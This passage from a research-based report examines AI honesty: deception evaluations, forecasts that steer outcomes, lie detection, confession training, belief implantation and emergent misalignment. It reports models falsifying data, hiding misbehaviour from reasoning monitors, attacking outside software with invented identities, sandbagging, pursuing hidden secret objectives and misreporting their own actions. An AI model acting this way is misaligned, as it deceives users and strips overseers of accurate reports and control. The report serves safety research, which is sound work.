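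Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception, found an even larger difference in a simulated research project on the welfare of AI models. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, and Sol in 36 of 100. When the instructions explained the harm inaccurate data would do, Astra falsified none in 20,000 runs. But in some of the earlier runs where Astra had falsified labels, it repeated the false claims to a human or held back corrections when questioned.

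On these tests the more capable model is also the more honest one, but OpenAI's measurements leave room for other explanations. At its highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it might be under evaluation in 50.6% of Apollo's samples. At the next setting down, the rate was 41.1%, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. A model that behaves well because it suspects it is being tested may behave differently with users. Given this awareness and the few days it had for testing, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

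OpenAI also replayed 54,218 of its own employees' coding tasks with each model. A monitor found minor or moderate misbehaviour in 13.6% of Astra's attempts and 19.5% of Sol's, and deception and concealed uncertainty both decreased. However, the monitor relies on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is better than Sol at controlling that reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. Some of the decline could therefore be because Astra's misbehaviour is harder to detect. That can't explain the result of the missing-search-tool test, where OpenAI judged only the final message.

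A model that is honest with its user may still deceive others. In simulated cybersecurity challenges, the UK's AI Security Institute observed Astra attacking open-source software projects outside its assignment. Its methods included inventing identities to deceive the developers. It attacked in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, and the institute doesn't yet know how much this affected its behaviour.

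Anthropic's documents also describe honesty and capability rising together. Its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model hallucinates and flatters much less than Sonnet 4.6, and that it is less aligned overall than the more capable Opus and Mythos models. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Mythos Preview did best of the Claude models tested on nearly every measure of honesty. Those measures include resistance to false premises and to pressure to change an answer, which AA-Omniscience doesn't test, so the results don't contradict Fable's high rate of wrong answers on that benchmark.

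The next OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Astra, broke the pattern. OpenAI abandoned its release in September 2026 after internal tests. The model showed more deception than its predecessor and sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had or hadn't done, according to a Reuters account in CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. It was also better than earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, according to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. The press accounts give no rates of deception, so it is unclear how much honesty declined.

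In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its authority and "avoiding laziness" when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on laziness. The trade-off is not itself about honesty, but persistence might affect honesty too, because a model penalised in training for giving up has less incentive to report that it couldn't finish. OpenAI has not said that this caused the deception.

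### What a correlation across models can show

Each new model usually differs from the last in size, training text, reasoning practice, human feedback and safety training at once. If Astra is both more knowledgeable and more honest than Sol, knowledge may have made it more honest, or OpenAI may have improved the two separately. OpenAI credits changes throughout Astra's training, from the choice of text to the grading in reinforcement learning. The correlation is still useful to someone choosing between the two models, but a developer can't infer much from it about what would happen if they trained the next model to know more and changed nothing else.

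Gemini 3.1 Pro guessed much less than Gemini 3 Pro while knowing about the same amount, so a model can guess less without knowing more. GPT-6.1 Astra could do more than its predecessor but reported its actions less honestly, so greater capability doesn't guarantee more honest reports. Knowledge could still help on average if everything else stayed fixed.

A survey of released models would also be biased towards finding that more capable models are more honest, because developers withhold some models that perform badly on honesty. A chart of public models would include Astra, which was capable and relatively honest, but leave out GPT-6.1 Astra, which was more capable and less honest. If other companies also withhold such models, capability and honesty would appear correlated in released models even if they were unrelated across all the models that companies train.

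Experiments that change only one part of training, as the warmth study did, avoid most of these problems. To test whether knowledge affects honesty, a developer could continue pretraining one copy of a model on additional factual text and another on an equal amount of text that adds little knowledge, then give both the same later training. If the first copy guessed or misreported its work less often, knowledge would be the likely cause. The comparison would have to include models of several sizes, since the effect might appear only in those capable enough to recognise what they don't know.

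## What happens when a prediction changes the outcome it predicts?

A proper scoring rule rewards honest forecasts only if the forecasts don't affect the events. A forecast of rain doesn't change whether it rains, but many other forecasts do influence what happens. A bank that thinks a borrower is likely to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Drivers who hear a forecast of heavy traffic may take another road, which makes the forecast wrong. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions performative because they influence the outcome they predict.

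Economists discussed the problem long before machine learning. According to *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023), Oskar Morgenstern, later a co-founder of game theory, argued that any authoritative economic forecast would change economic activity and so invalidate itself. Three scholars later replied that forecasters can allow for the effect of their own forecasts. As long as a small change in the forecast never makes the probability of the event jump, at least one forecast will still be correct after everyone has read it. Such a forecast is called self-consistent, but the forecaster may have no reason to announce it.

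### The bank run

Suppose a well-known forecaster announces a probability p that customers will rush to withdraw their money from a bank. A higher p makes more customers panic, and the chance of a run becomes 0.1 + 0.8p. The forecaster knows this, so she can make her forecast match that chance by announcing p = 0.5, the only solution to p = 0.1 + 0.8p.

| Announced chance of a run | Resulting chance of a run | Error | Expected Brier score |
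|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 10 points | 0.10 |
| 30% | 34% | 4 points | 0.226 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 66% | 4 points | 0.226 |
| 100% | 90% | 10 points | 0.10 |

The expected Brier score for a forecast of p is 0.1 + 0.6p(1 − p) here, which is highest at 50%. Lower scores are better, so 50%, the only self-consistent forecast, gets the worst expected score.

If p is the announced chance of a run and q is the resulting chance, the expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). For ordinary events the forecaster can't change q, so she does best by making the first term zero. When her forecast affects q, she can also reduce the second term by making the outcome more predictable. Announcing 100% makes the first term 0.01, because the forecast is ten points off, but it cuts the second term from 0.25 to 0.09.

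The logarithmic score discourages claims of certainty but leaves the same incentive. Under that score, she does best by announcing about 96% or about 4%. Announcing 96% makes a run about 87% likely.

The forecaster in this example has no preference between a run and a calm week, since announcing 0% or 100% earns the same score. A small change to the bank would give her a preference. If the chance of a run were 0.12 + 0.8p, announcing 100% would score 0.08, better than the 0.12 for announcing 0%. A forecaster who cared only about accuracy would then announce 100%, raising the chance of a run to 92%.

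### How far forecasts can stray

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that this problem can arise under every strictly proper scoring rule. They call a forecast honest if it matches what the forecaster believes once she takes into account that she has made it, so only self-consistent forecasts are honest. For any such rule, and any self-consistent forecast strictly between 0 and 100%, there is some way that forecasts could influence the outcome that would make a different forecast score better.

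They also prove that if the pattern of influence is drawn at random from a reasonably smooth range, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a self-consistent one between 0 and 100%. Near a self-consistent forecast, a small misstatement barely worsens the forecaster's expected score, and she can improve it by more if the misstatement makes the outcome more predictable. For the slightly weaker bank, the self-consistent forecast is 60%. If she says 61% instead, the chance of a run rises to 60.8%. Her error adds only 0.000004 to her expected score, while the greater predictability of the outcome lowers it by about 0.0017, which is an improvement because lower scores are better.

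How wrong the forecast can be depends on its influence, which is the largest change in the event's probability per point of change in the forecast. For the bank, the influence is 0.8. Oesterheld and colleagues show that under the Brier score, the best-scoring forecast of a yes-or-no event is wrong by at most half the influence. For example, if a forecast of p gives an event a probability of 0.7 + 0.2p, the self-consistent forecast is 87.5%, but the forecaster scores best by announcing 100%, which makes the probability 90%. The error is ten percentage points, or half the influence of 0.2.

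When the probability changes linearly with the forecast, as in these examples, the largest possible error is 25 points, at an influence of 0.5. Above that, the maximum shrinks because the forecast comes closer to fulfilling itself. The bank forecaster is therefore only ten points off even though her announcement is 50 points from the honest one, so a small calibration error doesn't rule out a large amount of steering.

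The errors are similar when there are more than two outcomes. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes, the average error was equivalent to moving about seven percentage points from one outcome to another, and the average distance from the self-consistent forecast was equivalent to moving about eleven.

For yes-or-no events, if the designer knows an upper limit on a forecast's influence on the outcome, Oesterheld and colleagues can construct a proper scoring rule whose best forecasts come as close to self-consistent as the designer wants. But the stakes under this rule grow exponentially with the probability. An expert might have millions of dollars at stake near 67% and a few cents near 50%, and a model trained on the rule might forecast much worse where the stakes are low. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any rule with this guarantee must have very uneven stakes. With three outcomes,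 no proper rule can make the gap from self-consistency arbitrarily small.

Another option is to divide the reward among many forecasters. In a prediction market where each trader has little influence, the price settles near a self-consistent forecast, because no single trader can move the outcome enough to gain from it. This protection would be weaker if many of the traders were copies of one AI model that all acted alike.

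### Honest forecasts that steer

Some situations have several self-consistent forecasts. In Oesterheld and colleagues' bank run example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be correct if published. All three are honest, but the bank's customers would much prefer the first. Under the Brier score, 10% and 90% score equally well, and better than 60%, because both make the outcome more predictable. The exponential rule gives the best score to either the highest or the lowest forecast, depending on how its designer sets it up.

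LawZero's footballer, who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the game, is in a similar position. Suppose Brazil has a 60% chance of winning if he plays his best. He could forecast 60% and expect a Brier score of 0.24, or forecast certain defeat and play badly enough to bring that score close to zero. Both forecasts are self-consistent. The second is accurate, calibrated and honest, so a test of those three properties would not reveal that he had cheated.

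The footballer can influence the result through his play as well as his forecast. An AI agent that forecasts the success of its own projects can likewise influence the result through its work, whereas a system that only answers questions can do so only through its answers.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that forecasters can always efficiently find predictions that pass demanding calibration tests even though they shape events. It warns that these predictions are not always desirable. Any remedy therefore has to address both the reward for inaccurate forecasts that steer events and the choice among accurate ones.

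### Scoring only forecasts nobody reads

One remedy is to reward a forecast only when it can't have influenced anybody. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose this for oracles, AI systems that only answer questions. On a small, randomly chosen share of questions, the operators hide the oracle's answer from everyone, and an automatic system scores it with a proper scoring rule once the outcome is known. On all other questions, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down before anyone reads its answer.

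The oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so it gains nothing by manipulating readers. Its best strategy is to report what would happen if its answer stayed hidden, which is why Armstrong and O'Rourke call it a counterfactual oracle.

The disadvantage of forecasting what would happen without publication is that people want to know what will happen after they read the forecast. If a bank has a 20% chance of a run without a published forecast, and publishing that figure raises the chance to 26%, the published forecast is too low. Armstrong and O'Rourke found the same kind of error when they trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of its original value plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 without a forecast therefore earned 7.8 after a forecast of 6.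 A forecast of 10.5 would have been correct. With training, the network's error on hidden forecasts fell to zero, but its error on published ones did not.

This kind of error can be an advantage in a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that lead someone to prevent the predicted outcome. An oracle that predicts what will happen if nobody acts helps them decide whether to act.

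The method also slows learning. If operators hide 1% of answers, the oracle learns from only one question in a hundred, and users never see those answers. An automatic system must be able to check each hidden answer, so an oracle can learn to predict whether a medical treatment works only if somebody tests the treatment without having read the oracle's prediction. The operators also cannot put a hidden question to a second oracle, because the first might then predict what would happen after people read the second one's answer.

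*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a version in which answers are hidden only in an imagined world the system uses for planning. Operators then don't have to withhold real answers, but the forecasts depend on how well the system models the imagined world.

### Training on the past

Another way to remove the reward for steering is to train only on events that have already happened, since the model's forecasts cannot change them. *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) describes training a language model this way. The researchers collected questions with known outcomes from Polymarket, a betting website. The model produced several lines of reasoning and forecasts for each question, and the researchers used the outcomes to train it. Its forecasts were better than those of the original model and of models trained on randomised outcomes.

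This method needs no hidden answers, and developers can use all of their data. But the trained model may not have learned how its own forecasts affect outcomes. If its records come from years when nobody published forecasts about banks, it will forecast 20% and miss the additional runs its announcement causes, as the counterfactual oracle does.

Records from years with published forecasts could help measure a forecast's effect, but isolating that effect is hard. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats the release of a predictive model as an intervention, so estimating its effect is a causal problem. For example, forecasters give weak banks worse forecasts. If those banks then have more runs, the records alone may not show how many runs the weakness caused and how many the forecasts caused.

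### Treating a released forecast as an intervention

LawZero combines training on fixed data with explicit questions about a forecast's effects. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, require the Predictor to answer questions such as how likely a bank run is if the system releases a forecast of 70%. The Predictor has to treat the release as an intervention, which can affect later events but is not evidence about earlier ones. If an independent expert forecast a 90% chance of a run, people could reasonably infer that the bank was already weak, but the Predictor must not infer this from the assumption that it will forecast 90% itself.

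The software around the Predictor then looks for a forecast q that satisfies

q = Q(run | do(release q))

where Q is the Predictor's estimate and "do" marks the intervention. For the first bank, the right-hand side is 0.1 + 0.8q, so the system releases 50%. Consequence-invariant training gives the Predictor no reward for the better scores that 0% or 100% would earn after release.

If several forecasts satisfy the equation, the software chooses among them using explicit rules that people can audit. It might choose the forecast with the lowest predicted risk of harm, which would probably be 10% for the bank with three self-consistent forecasts.

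Sometimes no forecast would be accurate once released. Suppose the government rescues the bank whenever the forecast chance of a run is 50% or higher. A rescue cuts the actual chance to 10%, and without one it is 80%. Any forecast of 50% or more is then too high, and any lower forecast is too low. Bengio and colleagues would let the software release a forecast that comes close to minimising the gap between the forecast and the resulting chance. Here that forecast is just under 50%, which is still about 30 points too low.

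This method depends on accurate estimates of how forecasts affect outcomes, and the stronger the effect, the more it magnifies errors in those estimates. Suppose the Predictor estimates the chance of a run as 0.14 + 0.8q when it is really 0.1 + 0.8q. It will release a forecast of 70% instead of 50%, and the chance of a run will rise to 66%. The forecast is only four points off, but the four-point error in the Predictor's estimate has made a run 16 points more likely than it would have been with the correct estimate.

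Bengio and colleagues suggest teaching the Predictor about such effects by setting up small artificial cases in which predictions influence outcomes and adding the results to its data. What it learns from these cases may not apply to real markets or elections.

Any rule for choosing among self-consistent forecasts also helps determine what happens in the world. Most people would accept a rule that avoids a bank run. But if an election had two self-consistent forecasts, each helping a different candidate to win, no choice between them would be neutral. The system could withhold both, but silence might also favour one candidate. LawZero's proposal makes such choices visible and leaves people to write the rules.

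### Whether retraining brings the incentive back

Developers retrain models on new data, which earlier forecasts may have shaped. Suppose a model first gives the original bank a 90% chance of a run. Runs then happen 82% of the time, so the retrained model says 82%. The next forecasts are about 76% and 70%, and after ten rounds the model says 54%. Each round rewards the model for matching past outcomes, and the forecasts move towards the honest 50%.

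Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles on a self-consistent model if the training penalty has a suitable shape and the model's influence on outcomes is not too strong. Otherwise it may never settle. For example, if drivers reacted to a forecast that a traffic jam had probability p by making its actual probability 1 − p, a forecast of 90% would lead to jams 10% of the time. The retrained model would then predict 10%, and jams would occur 90% of the time.

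When there are several self-consistent forecasts, the model's starting forecast can determine which one retraining reaches. For the bank with three of them, a model that starts above 60% ends at 90%, and one that starts below 60% ends at 10%. A poor first forecast could therefore leave the bank with a lasting high risk of a run, even though the model has no incentive to steer the outcome.

The incentive to steer outcomes returns if developers choose models by their accuracy after release. Suppose a company tries two models in different cities. One announces 50% for every bank, and the other announces 100%. Their expected Brier scores are 0.25 and 0.10, so the company keeps the second. This choice rewards steering even though neither model's training did.

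*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) reports a similar effect in experiments. It calls an incentive hidden if a learning system behaves as though the incentive were absent, and shows that changing the training method can reveal it. One such method is population-based training, which trains many models side by side and replaces the weaker ones with copies of the stronger. In the paper's tests, this could lead to high rates of unwanted behaviour, in which a system gains by changing the data it will face.

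LawZero's rules allow retraining on the effects of old forecasts but forbid this kind of selection. The rules can't stop customers from preferring the company with the best forecasting record, which could be a company whose model steered events.

Some researchers deliberately aim for the best score after release. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that retraining can settle on models that perform far worse than the best available, and they develop methods that directly optimise performance after release. For the bank, this would mean replacing a forecast that scores 0.25 with one that scores 0.10. That makes sense for a user who only wants predictable outcomes, but it gives up the honesty that Oesterheld and colleagues want to protect.

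Experiments on whether language models learn to steer events through their forecasts are hard to find. The model trained on Polymarket questions could not have learned to do this from those outcomes, and the researchers did not test for it. The case for concern therefore rests on proofs and experiments with simpler systems. Under the Brier score, if the chance of a yes-or-no event moves by at most 0.02 points for each point of change in the forecast, the best-scoring forecast is wrong by at most one percentage point. The incentive to steer events would matter more if millions of people, or the banks themselves, acted on the same model's forecasts.

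## Is a consistent lie harder to keep up than the truth?

A system that misstates one thing still has to answer other questions about the same subject. If it falsely says that a dam is sound, someone can ask how much water is seeping through the wall, what last year's inspection found, or what it would cost to insure the houses below. Facts are connected, so honest answers to some of these questions will contradict the false one. The system can either give those honest answers, and someone may notice the contradiction, or support the first falsehood with others, which people can also check. An honest, well-informed system avoids this problem because true statements never contradict each other.

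The logic is sound, but it doesn't show what real systems do. A model that states a falsehood might contradict itself in ways people can find, or it might give false answers that are consistent with each other. Bengio's team relies on such consistency being rare when it argues that a harmful plan would take many separate errors.

### Four answers about a dam

Suppose an inspector asks an AI system four questions: how likely the dam's wall is to be cracked, how likely the dam is to leak this year if the wall is cracked, how likely it is to leak if the wall isn't cracked, and how likely it is to leak overall. The first three answers determine the fourth. If A is "the wall is cracked" and B is "the dam will leak this year", then

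P(B) = P(A) × P(B given A) + (1 − P(A)) × P(B given not A)

If the system's real answers to the first three questions are 30%, 80% and 10%, the overall chance of a leak is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 31%. The table shows what happens if the system lies to make the dam look safer.

| What the system misstates | Cracked | Leak if cracked | Leak if not cracked | Overall chance these imply | Overall chance it states |
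|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 80% | 10% | 31% | 31% |
| Overall chance of a leak | 30% | 80% | 10% | 31% | 15% |
| Chance of a crack | 7% | 80% | 10% | 15% | 31% |
| Both of these | 7% | 80% | 10% | 15% | 15% |
| Overall chance, and the danger of a crack | 30% | 27% | 10% | 15% | 15% |

Misstating one answer leaves a gap of 16 points. The inspector then knows that at least one of the four answers is wrong, but not which, or whether the system lied or made a mistake.

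The system can close the gap by misstating a second answer, but that answer is connected to other facts too. Suppose the next inspection has a 90% chance of finding damp patches if the wall is cracked and a 20% chance if it isn't. The honest forecast is 41%, but a system that has put the chance of a crack at 7% must say 25% to stay consistent. One inspection would be weak evidence against that forecast, but if the system did this for a hundred similar dams, inspectors would find damp patches at about 41 of them instead of 25.

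The lie in the last row is easier to keep up. The system can forecast the inspection honestly and misstate only how dangerous cracks are, so exposing the lie would take records of what happened to other cracked dams. A system could also choose a false chance of a crack and calculate every other answer from it. Those answers would pass any number of checks of this kind, and only outside evidence could expose the lie.

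A lie is therefore harder to keep up when more checkable facts surround it. Many such facts bear on a claim about a dam, almost none on a claim about a stranger's birthday, and perhaps few on a system's account of its own plans until it acts on them.

### Contradictions without lies

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested language models' forecasts against ten rules, including the one in the dam example. They wanted a way to judge forecasts about distant events without waiting for the outcomes. They treated each forecast as a price at which the forecaster would accept bets, and measured inconsistency by the profit someone could make from those bets whatever happened. A forecaster fails a check if the contradiction is at least as bad as giving an event a 50% chance and its opposite a 60% chance.

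They tested models including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-mini on questions from forecasting websites and questions written from news articles. The table shows three of the checks. A positive correlation means that the more consistent forecasters had better Brier scores.

| Check | Correlation, website questions | Correlation, news questions | o1-mini failures, website | o1-mini failures, news |
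|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 | 58% | 52% |
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 | 41% | 66% |
| The rule from the dam example | 0.20 | −0.11 | 47% | 45% |

Over all ten checks, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.49, so consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. The dam rule predicted accuracy poorly by this measure, but by a second measure of inconsistency its correlation on the website questions was 0.77. This difference suggests that such correlations are unstable when they are based on few forecasters.

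Paleka and colleagues wrote a program that asked GPT-4o mini logically related questions and adjusted its forecasts to agree with each other. This made the forecasts more consistent on the checks the program used, but it didn't reliably improve their consistency on other checks or their accuracy, as measured by Brier score. A forecaster with no knowledge of the subject can pass the first and third checks in the table by answering 50% to every question.

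The failure rates matter more for catching lies. Nobody had given o1-mini a reason to mislead, yet it failed the dam check nearly half the time. If every lie caused a failure and honest forecasts failed 47% of the time, a failure would only about double the odds that a model had lied. A modest lie could easily be mistaken for an ordinary error. These models date from 2024, and better forecasting could make lies easier to detect, because they would stand out more in a model that rarely contradicted itself.

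### Asking a liar more questions

*How to Catch an AI Liar* (Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues, 2023), an early experiment on questioning models, tested whether telling a lie affects a model's answers to logically unrelated questions. The researchers counted a wrong answer as a lie only if the model answered the same question correctly under normal conditions. They instructed GPT-3.5 to lie and then asked it 48 fixed yes-or-no questions, such as whether Venezuela is in Asia or whether it is ever wrong to lie. Some were nonsense, including one in an invented language. A simple statistical model trained on the answers could detect whether GPT-3.5 had just lied.

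The detector separated lies from honest answers almost perfectly on new topics, with an AUROC above 0.99. It also worked on most of the models the researchers had fine-tuned to lie, but it did worse on lies that nobody had requested.

| Kind of lie | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Lying on new topics when told to | above 0.99 |
| Lying about one topic only | 0.98 |
| Lying to achieve a goal, such as selling a phone | 0.76 |
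| Agreeing with a user's wrong answer | 0.42 |

An AUROC of 0.42 is worse than chance. Using the model's probabilities of "yes" and "no" instead of its answers raised it to 0.74.

These results give little direct support to the claim that lies are hard to keep consistent, because most of the questions had nothing to do with the lie. The detector seems to have picked up a general tendency to go on lying. Its score closely tracked the chance that the model's next answers would be lies, and when the researchers inserted false answers into a truthful model's responses, the detector did not classify them as lies. In the goal-directed scenarios, a version of the detector that used only factual questions had an AUROC of 0.53, barely better than chance, because a model that lies to sell a phone can still answer unrelated questions truthfully.

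GPT-3.5 reaffirmed its lies in more than 80% of follow-up questions, and it never admitted to lying when the researchers asked "Did you just lie?"

*Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), a later study for Anthropic, compared such techniques in five settings. In one, the researchers trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to follow secret instructions written in a simple cipher and to deny having any. In another, they trained it to solve maths problems badly unless the prompt contained a password. They then showed each model its own conversations and asked it which ones contained falsehoods.

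This worked fairly well, with an average AUROC of 0.82, and 0.88 for the best method. The models had learned to tell a lie but not to defend it when the question came up in another context. Wang and colleagues take this as some evidence that coherent deception "may not easily arise by default", but they did not seriously try to build a model that lied coherently.

The maths setting shows how hard such evidence is to interpret. The researchers had the model continue its conversations by writing the user's next message. In these messages, the model pointed out an error after 77% of wrong solutions, which suggests that it could detect that something was wrong. But it also found fault with 40% of the correct solutions.

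In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) looked for a sign common to different kinds of lie. They collected about 200,000 examples from open models in twelve settings, including flattery, false explanations of the model's own reasoning, and deliberately poor performance. Fine-tuning a detector raised its AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie it had seen in training. On new kinds it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than simply asking a model that had not been fine-tuned. The detectors had apparently learned features specific to each setting.

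A large model, Qwen3-235B, reached 0.98 to 0.99 without such training. Greater capability therefore helped with detection here, although the conversations the judge read sometimes showed the pressure to lie. Models also judged lies better when asked whether "the AI" had lied than when asked whether "you" had. The lack of a common sign doesn't refute the idea that lies cause contradictions, since a lie about a dam and a lie about a chess move would contradict different facts.

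### Lies that the experiments leave out

Most of these studies identify a lie by finding a contradiction. Pacchiardi's team used only questions that the model answers correctly when nobody asks it to lie. Hopkins and colleagues asked for the model's belief in a neutral setting, then looked for a different answer under pressure. MASK works similarly. A model that gave the same false answer in every setting would count as mistaken, not dishonest. The studies can therefore show that many lies are inconsistent, but not that consistent lies are rare.

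Researchers who train a model to lie know which falsehood they taught it, but the training may also have changed what the model believes. A model that has learned to say the sky is green might believe it, or might produce the words by reflex. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving point out that a lie detector can be tested properly only on models that believe the opposite of what they say. They surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to misbehave, and for most of them found only limited evidence of such beliefs.

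Even the labels are uncertain, since GPT-5 changed about a quarter of those in the study by Hopkins and colleagues when it reviewed them with more information. A model playing a press officer may have contradicted its neutral answer because it was acting, as critics of MASK have also argued.

Questioning also has more general limits. It tests only what a system asserts, not what it leaves out, and someone has to know which questions to ask and be able to act on the answers. If developers penalise the lies that a detector catches, the model may become honest or learn to avoid detection. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025) found that such training reduced deception under the right conditions, including a detector that catches a large share of lies and training that keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

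### Training models to confess

Developers can also reduce the need for detection by training models to admit what they have done. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, did this with 770 short conversations in which GPT-4.1 answered a school-level question, correctly in half of them and wrongly in the rest. The user then asked whether the answer was true, and the model replied honestly.

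The researchers tested the model on much longer tasks, in which they gave it a hidden objective as well as the one the user knew about and told it to keep the hidden one secret. For example, while planning a trip it had to send the user's location to an outside email address. They then questioned the model and calculated an F1 score, which combines the share of hidden objectives it admitted with the share of its admissions that were correct. A perfect score is 1.

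| Result | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score for admitting a hidden objective | 0 | 0.98 |
| Details of the objective revealed, across four tasks | 0% | 28–100% |

False confessions were rare, at 0–1%. In three of the four tasks, the model revealed as many details as before even when the researchers gave it an innocent cover story to use.

Training the model to admit small factual errors thus also led it to admit serious secrets, although the training examples contained none. This suggests that honest reporting is hard to confine to one subject. But the model completed its hidden objectives as often as before, so training made it more honest about its behaviour without improving the behaviour. The objectives came from the prompt, and a model might describe written instructions more readily than a goal it had acquired in training.

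The model also confessed most fully when the researchers began with a multiple-choice question and moved on to open ones, because it tended to stick to its first honest answer. GPT-3.5 had stuck to its lies in much the same way, so a model's tendency to agree with its earlier answers can preserve a falsehood as easily as a truth.

Wang and colleagues tried a similar approach on Claude models, training them on confessions unrelated to the five test settings. In one confession, a car-repair assistant admits that its instructions tell it to play down brake faults. Average honesty across the settings rose from 27% to 52%, and adding a prompt that encouraged honesty raised it to 65%. The improvement was smaller in the setting where they asked a model about a hidden goal it had learned in training. Honesty there reached 36% with confession training, compared with 10% with prompting.

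Confession training can raise or lower accuracy. Li and colleagues trained their model to give some wrong answers so that it would have errors to admit. Wang's team, by contrast, recovered 58% of the maths performance that the password-locked model had been withholding. When a model gives wrong answers but could give right ones, making it more honest also makes it more accurate.

### False beliefs that hold together

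A model's answers can be consistent and still wrong, as when it has learned a popular myth as fact. Paleka and colleagues cite a study by Raj and co-authors that found little or no correlation between models' consistency across paraphrases and their accuracy on TruthfulQA.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested whether researchers can create such a false belief deliberately. They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. One was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. They compared three methods:

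- **Prompting.** They told the model the false fact in its instructions, as persuasively as possible.
- **Direct editing.** They changed the parts of the network associated with the fact.
- **Synthetic documents.** They trained the model on 40,000 invented articles, textbook passages and other documents from a world in which the fact was true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web documents.

To test whether the beliefs spread, they gave the model tasks that involved the fact only indirectly, such as writing software for an oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. They also told the model that it had learned something false and should reason from first principles, and they had another model argue with it over four turns.

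Direct editing did badly throughout. It often implanted one consequence of the false fact but not the others, as one would expect if isolated falsehoods are hard to maintain. Prompted models used the false fact in related tasks but often gave it up when challenged.

The synthetic documents were much more effective. Except for the most absurd claims, the false beliefs carried over to related questions and survived the debate, in which the model sometimes tried to persuade its opponent. Longer reasoning didn't correct them either. When the researchers implanted the cake belief in Qwen3-32B, the model recalled while reasoning that 350°F is the common advice. Extra questions had given it more chances to notice the contradiction, but it explained the contradiction away and still settled on 450°F.

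Beliefs that conflicted with basic knowledge were more fragile. A model trained to think that gravity follows an inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Slocum and colleagues could also use a smaller model's internal activity to tell most of the implanted falsehoods from truths, but not the most plausible ones, such as invented news dated after the model's training data ended.

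By most of the tests, these models believed what they said, so they were not lying. In the terms of *Truthful AI*, they were honest but deluded. This result is a serious problem for anyone who relies on questioning alone, because they would find neither a contradiction nor a hidden true belief. Someone who controlled a model's training data could make it sincerely assert a falsehood.

The researchers had to supply thousands of documents of background and supporting detail to make a falsehood consistent, because a single edit was not enough. The method worked best where little of what the model had learned contradicted the claim. A deceptive system would have to work out the supporting falsehoods itself while retaining the truth well enough to act on it, which these experiments did not test.

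### Bad training that spreads

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, writing insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. They called this emergent misalignment. OpenAI's follow-up, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), found the same effect after training on incorrect answers in many other fields. The effect also appeared in models trained by reinforcement learning and in models that had never had safety training.

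This is evidence that falsehood is hard to confine to one subject. A developer who trained a model to give bad advice about cars might find that it also gave bad advice about health, where somebody would notice. Good behaviour also spreads, since a small amount of training on good examples could reverse the effect, even when the examples had nothing to do with safety.

The explanation for why the misbehaviour spread supports the opposite conclusion. OpenAI's researchers searched the model for features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to particular concepts. One feature, which they called a "toxic persona", influenced the misbehaviour especially strongly. Strengthening it made the model behave worse on many subjects, and suppressing it made the model behave better.

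In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models, including some related to deception and manipulation. Strengthening a single feature in a well-behaved model produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. Adjusting single features in misaligned models reduced their misbehaviour almost to normal. The researchers searched a million web documents for the source of these features and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agents. A model that learns to predict such stories may acquire a whole character, so that its answers on different subjects become misaligned together.

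A single feature could cause thousands of errors, which strengthens the objection that a dangerous Predictor may be less rare than Bengio's team expects.

However, a toxic persona is bad at lying because it misbehaves so widely that people can easily notice. Its feature also helped OpenAI's researchers tell misaligned models from aligned ones, sometimes before the models' answers revealed the problem. Even when a model gives many bad answers, they may not be consistent with each other. To keep up a lie about the dam, a system would have to misstate the few facts that might expose the lie and tell the truth about everything else.

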